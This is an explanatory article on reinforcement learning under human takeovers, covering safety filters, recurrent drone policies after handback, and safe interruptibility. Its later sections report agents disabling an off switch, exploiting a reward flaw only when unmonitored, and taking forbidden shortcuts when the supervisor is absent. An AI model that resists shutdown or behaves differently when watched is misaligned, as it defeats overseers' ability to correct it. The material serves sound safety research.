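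To fill this gap, their program generates states in which a robot is close to, and moving towards, an obstacle, a wall or another robot, so no robot has to enter these states. The filter works out a safe command for each state, and the policy learns to give that command. With this addition, there were no collisions in 300 runs with three robots, and there were collisions in 7% of runs with 16 robots.

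Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that small errors don't build up the way they can with a cloned policy. Suppose the safe area ends ten centimetres short of a box, and the speed limit from the CBF-RL example applies to that boundary. If the robot's speed always stays less than 0.1 m/s above the limit, it may cross the boundary but will never touch the box. The proof assumes that robots can change speed instantly. In a test with up to five real quadrotors flying at a time without a filter, all of them reached their goals without contact in 17 of 18 flights.

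A person can't supply commands for thousands of made-up states. The closest equivalent for human supervisors is PPL, which applies one correction to several predicted states.

The alternative is to keep the source of interventions in place after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) considers an ideal filter, which prevents every safety violation and otherwise restricts the robot as little as possible. It proves that training with this filter does not reduce long-run performance if the same filter stays on afterwards. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses one filter for both training and use, and the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. Keeping the filter is reasonable when it is a formula running on the robot's computer, but a human supervisor would have to stay for as long as the robot is in service.

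### A memory formed under someone else's steering

The corridor robot's input is its last five camera frames, so one second after a handback it no longer includes anything from the takeover. The input to IARL's drone covered the last 2.5 seconds. Other policies have a *recurrent* network, which carries a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, from each step to the next and has no fixed cut-off for past observations. The network keeps updating its hidden state during a takeover, but the observations come from a path the person chose.

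*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studies how a simulated drone behaves after a person hands back control. The drone flies at 1.5 m/s through an area 20 metres square and sets its turning rate ten times a second. It has to reach a destination while avoiding ten other aircraft. The task requires memory, because the drone can see the destination for only half a second before losing sight of it for four seconds. It also receives the positions of at most three aircraft, often late or not at all. In runs with three other aircraft, a policy without memory succeeded only about 10% of the time.

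The standard policy was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps, adds and uses. Conrad and colleagues trained it with PPO for five million steps. By the end of training, half of the runs included a takeover of 0.5 to 2 seconds, so the policy had been interrupted many times before the tests began. The program masked the takeover steps when it updated the policy, as IARL does.

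Five programs acted as supervisors:

- A hand-written rule that saw only what the drone saw.
- A planner that knew the true positions of all aircraft and steered safely towards the destination.
- A cautious program that turned away from the nearest aircraft and ignored the destination.
- A hostile program that steered away from the destination and towards other aircraft, stopping short of an immediate collision.
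- A program that flew straight on, as a drone might after losing its radio link.

The researchers ran every test scene twice, with the same starting position and random seed for the traffic. In one run the policy flew throughout. In the other, a supervisor took over after 10 or 14 seconds and steered for one or two seconds. The main settings each had 500 pairs of runs. The researchers left out pairs with a collision during the takeover or in the 1.5 seconds after it, because the supervisor could have caused it.

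With the standard policy, the drone collided after handback in 15% of pairs in which the uninterrupted drone did not. In 23% of pairs, the interrupted drone failed its mission and the uninterrupted one succeeded. Conrad and colleagues call these *lost successes*.

Both figures leave out the pairs in which the interruption helped. If a policy failed at random in 10% of runs, whether or not anyone interrupted it, only the interrupted run would fail in 9% of pairs, even though the interruption did no harm. The figures are therefore better for comparing policies than for measuring the damage from a takeover, and even that comparison favours a policy that fails less often in general.

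### Moving one drone's memory into another

A takeover also leaves the drone in a different place, which could cause the failures by itself. To separate the two effects, Conrad and colleagues added a third run, in which they replayed the uninterrupted flight up to the moment of handback and then replaced the drone's memory with the interrupted drone's. Position, heading and current observation stayed the same. This *transplant* raised the collision rate after handback by 4.6% (presumably percentage points). Disturbed memory can therefore cause collisions, though Conrad and colleagues say the changed flight path contributes too.

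The transplant is an imperfect test because the hidden state also holds an estimate of the drone's position, and the transplanted estimate comes from a drone that may be a few metres away. Some of the extra collisions could come from this mismatch, which a drone that keeps its own memory wouldn't have. Transplanting the memory of an uninterrupted drone from an equally distant position would show how many collisions the mismatch causes.

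Other measurements support the role of memory. The researchers trained simple linear models to estimate facts from the hidden state, such as the distance to the nearest aircraft. These estimates became less accurate after a takeover, especially for past events, which new observations can't replace. Lost successes made up 39% of pairs where accuracy had dropped least and 54% where it had dropped most. The link remained after the researchers controlled for position, heading and distance to other aircraft at handback.

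The disturbance also lasts in real flights, because a different memory leads to a different turn, which leads to different observations and so to a different memory. After handback, the memories of the interrupted and uninterrupted policies therefore converge much more slowly than when both policies receive identical observations, which soon makes their memories similar again.

One long takeover reduced the drone's success more than several short ones. The drone lost 48% of its successes after a single two-second takeover, but about 30% after four half-second takeovers. It lost 35% after three one-second takeovers, even though these lasted three seconds in total. Conrad and colleagues attribute the difference to the policy having time to recover between short takeovers, but a long takeover probably also carries the drone further off its route.

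Erasing the drone's memory at handback made collisions more frequent, because it also removed information about the destination and the traffic. Freezing or hiding the observations during the takeover didn't reliably help either.

### Telling the policy that someone else was steering

The three new designs all receive two additional inputs: the command the policy proposed at the previous step, and a flag that shows whether a supervisor replaced it. They differ in how this information reaches the memory:

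- *Dual-feature* processes the flight data and the takeover data separately at first and then stores both in one memory.
- *Dual-memory* has one memory for the flight and another for takeovers, and combines them only when it chooses a command.
- *Gated* uses the takeover data to strengthen, weaken or shift each piece of flight data before it enters the memory.

All three did better than the standard policy in most tests:

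| Test | Measure | Standard policy | New designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers at fixed times | Collisions after handback | 15% | 4–6% |
| Takeovers at fixed times | Lost successes | 23% | 7–14% |
| Takeovers more likely as other aircraft come closer | Lost successes | 47% | 24–38% |
| Takeovers by a person | Lost successes | 65% | 21–25% |

With takeovers at fixed times, the best results were 74% fewer collisions after handback and 69% fewer lost successes than with the standard policy. Performance without interruptions was no worse. In another test, a supervisor took over every time an aircraft came within two metres. The rate of lost successes was then 24% for dual-feature and 29% for gated, but 47% for dual-memory, which was hardly better than the standard policy.

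Dual-feature is the simplest of the three and was among the best. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the policy any information about the takeover, and less from the network's architecture. A standard LSTM with the same two inputs would be a useful comparison.

Programs supervised the drone in all the main tests. The last row of the table comes from a single human operator, who took over once per flight in 40 simulated flights per design. With so few flights, each percentage could be off by about 15 points, but the gap between 65% and 25% is too large to be chance alone. The simulated drone moved in only two dimensions, and no real drone has flown with these designs. The paper also calls for more training runs.

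Handing back control can be unsafe even when the path ahead is clear. A rule that returns control when the robot's proposed actions match the person's commands would detect some cases where the robot's memory has been disturbed, but the robot can propose the same turn as the person while its estimate of where the destination lies is wrong.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

Takeovers during training can also change what the robot tries to do. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch one from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person switches it off and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, fetching earns an average of 0.5, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Its owner wanted it to fetch boxes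 and did not mean the rescues to discourage that.

An interruption in their framework has three parts: a rule I for when it may start, a probability θ that it then takes effect, and a policy that controls the robot during the interruption. A learner is *safely interruptible* if, despite interruptions during learning, it ends up choosing the actions that would be best if it were never interrupted again. This must hold for any rule and any interrupting policy. The robot should neither avoid interruptions nor seek them.

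Whether an algorithm meets this condition depends on how it values the next state. Q-learning, which is off-policy, moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over all possible next actions. Sarsa, an on-policy algorithm, uses

r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that was carried out next, even if a person chose it.

Suppose a robot is one step from a doorway. Going through is worth 10, being stopped there is worth 2, and a person stops the robot half the time. With γ = 0.9 and no reward for the step itself, Q-learning values the approach at 0.9 × 10 = 9. Sarsa values it at 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 on average, where 6 is the mean of 10 and 2. If a longer route is worth 7, the robot trained with Q-learning uses the doorway and the one trained with Sarsa takes the longer route. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by drawing a′, the next action in its update,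 from the robot's own policy, whatever the person did.

Their proof for Q-learning requires the robot to try every action in every state repeatedly, so a person can't interrupt every time. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the probability of interruption at the nth visit to a state is 1 − 1/√n. This probability reaches 90% at the 100th visit, but by then the robot has gone uninterrupted about 19 times. No supervisor would accept that at the edge of a loading dock. If the supervisor always steps in at certain states, the robot never gets to learn them, and the guarantee fails there.

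### One robot takes the short route, another disables the switch

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this analysis to any situation in which the executed action can differ from the chosen one. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* adds one function to the usual description of states, actions and rewards:

P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that the robot carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. Without a supervisor, it is π(a | s). With takeovers, it is the mixture of robot and human policies described at the start. It can also describe a safety filter or a damaged motor.

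A small grid from Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, shows the difference. A robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. The direct route leads through a square where, half the time, a supervisor freezes the robot until the run ends after 100 steps. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the freezing. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the lengths of the two routes as 8 and 12 steps, which leads to these totals:

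| | Direct route | Detour to the button |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody interrupts | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 12 = 38 |
| With interruptions | (42 − 100) / 2 = −29 | 38 |

A learner that leaves interruptions out of its values rates the direct route at 42 and the route that disables the switch at 38, so it takes the direct route. If it includes interruptions, the direct route's value falls to −29 and it goes to disable the switch. In Langlois and Everitt's experiments, Q-learning and the corrected Sarsa took the direct route. Ordinary Sarsa pressed the button that disables the switch, as did an evolutionary method that tries out whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward.

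Whether the robot leaves the switch alone depends on whether the override enters the value of the next state, not on whether learning is off-policy or on-policy, as Leike and colleagues had suggested. The corrected Sarsa is on-policy and still leaves the switch alone. The recorded action also matters, because the off-policy algorithm that Leike and colleagues tested was indifferent to interruptions only when they stored the action carried out rather than the one the robot had proposed.

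The robot should not be indifferent to every override, though. On another grid, a flask of whisky makes most of the robot's later moves random. The learners that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they treated the random moves as outside the task. A patch of oil on a corridor floor could have the same effect if the program recorded the wheels' actual movement as the robot's action. Langlois and Everitt say the designer must choose how to treat each kind of override. The program should record the executed command when a person takes over, but when the robot slips, it should record the command the robot gave and treat the slip as part of the world.

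### Avoiding the box or avoiding the supervisor

A navigation trainer wants the robot to learn from takeovers so that it avoids the situations that call for them, but without learning to avoid the person who takes over. Neither kind of learner achieves both.

A learner that is completely indifferent to being stopped doesn't learn to avoid the mistake that got it stopped. In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, a learner could do a job honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward for an extra point, and a supervisor stopped it if a simulation showed it exploiting the flaw. Q-learning kept trying to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor kept stopping it. The evolutionary method learned to be honest in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real job. Langlois and Everitt prefer Q-learning's behavior because it makes the faulty reward obvious. On a road, however, a robot that behaved this way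 would need rescuing from the same mistake indefinitely.

Penalizing the robot for takeovers solves that problem but treats correction as a measure of danger. In IARL, HACO and RLIF, a robot can reduce the penalty by keeping clear of boxes, but it could also do so by driving where its supervisor can't see it. Luo and colleagues use no other reward in RLIF, so the robot receives no penalty for a collision out of the supervisor's sight.

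IARL's drone had no opportunity to misbehave unsupervised, because the remote control could override it at any time. Leike and colleagues used a grid world in which a supervisor was present in half of the runs and punished a forbidden short cut only in those runs. Both algorithms they tested learned to take the short cut whenever the supervisor was away. Their robots could observe directly whether anyone was watching, but a delivery robot might have to infer it from, say, a person standing nearby with a joystick.

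Orseau and Armstrong's definition doesn't answer this question for robots like the one in the corridor, because it assumes that someone has already written a correct reward. If a robot learns about its task only from takeovers, it has no separate task to learn as if nobody interrupted. Like the corrected Sarsa, PVP4Real values the next state by the action the robot itself would choose. But its labels can make places where the person once helped attractive to the robot, and a safely interruptible robot should neither avoid nor seek interruptions.

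A takeover flag alone doesn't distinguish takeovers that prevent danger from those that correct the robot's behavior. A supervisor can label each takeover, as in APPLI, or a program can reconstruct the scene and check whether a collision would have followed. The penalty can then apply only to predicted collisions. The robot can still learn by copying the person's commands.

If there is a task reward, Q-OIL's pair of value networks partly achieves this. Teegavarapu and colleagues designed the pair to stop robots from provoking takeovers, but it should also give robots no reason to avoid a takeover, apart from any task reward they lose through the takeover itself.

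A trainer could also test for the difference directly by building two equally safe corridors of the same length and letting the joystick work in only one of them. A robot that has learned about boxes should use both equally often, while one that has learned to avoid takeovers will prefer the corridor where the joystick doesn't work.
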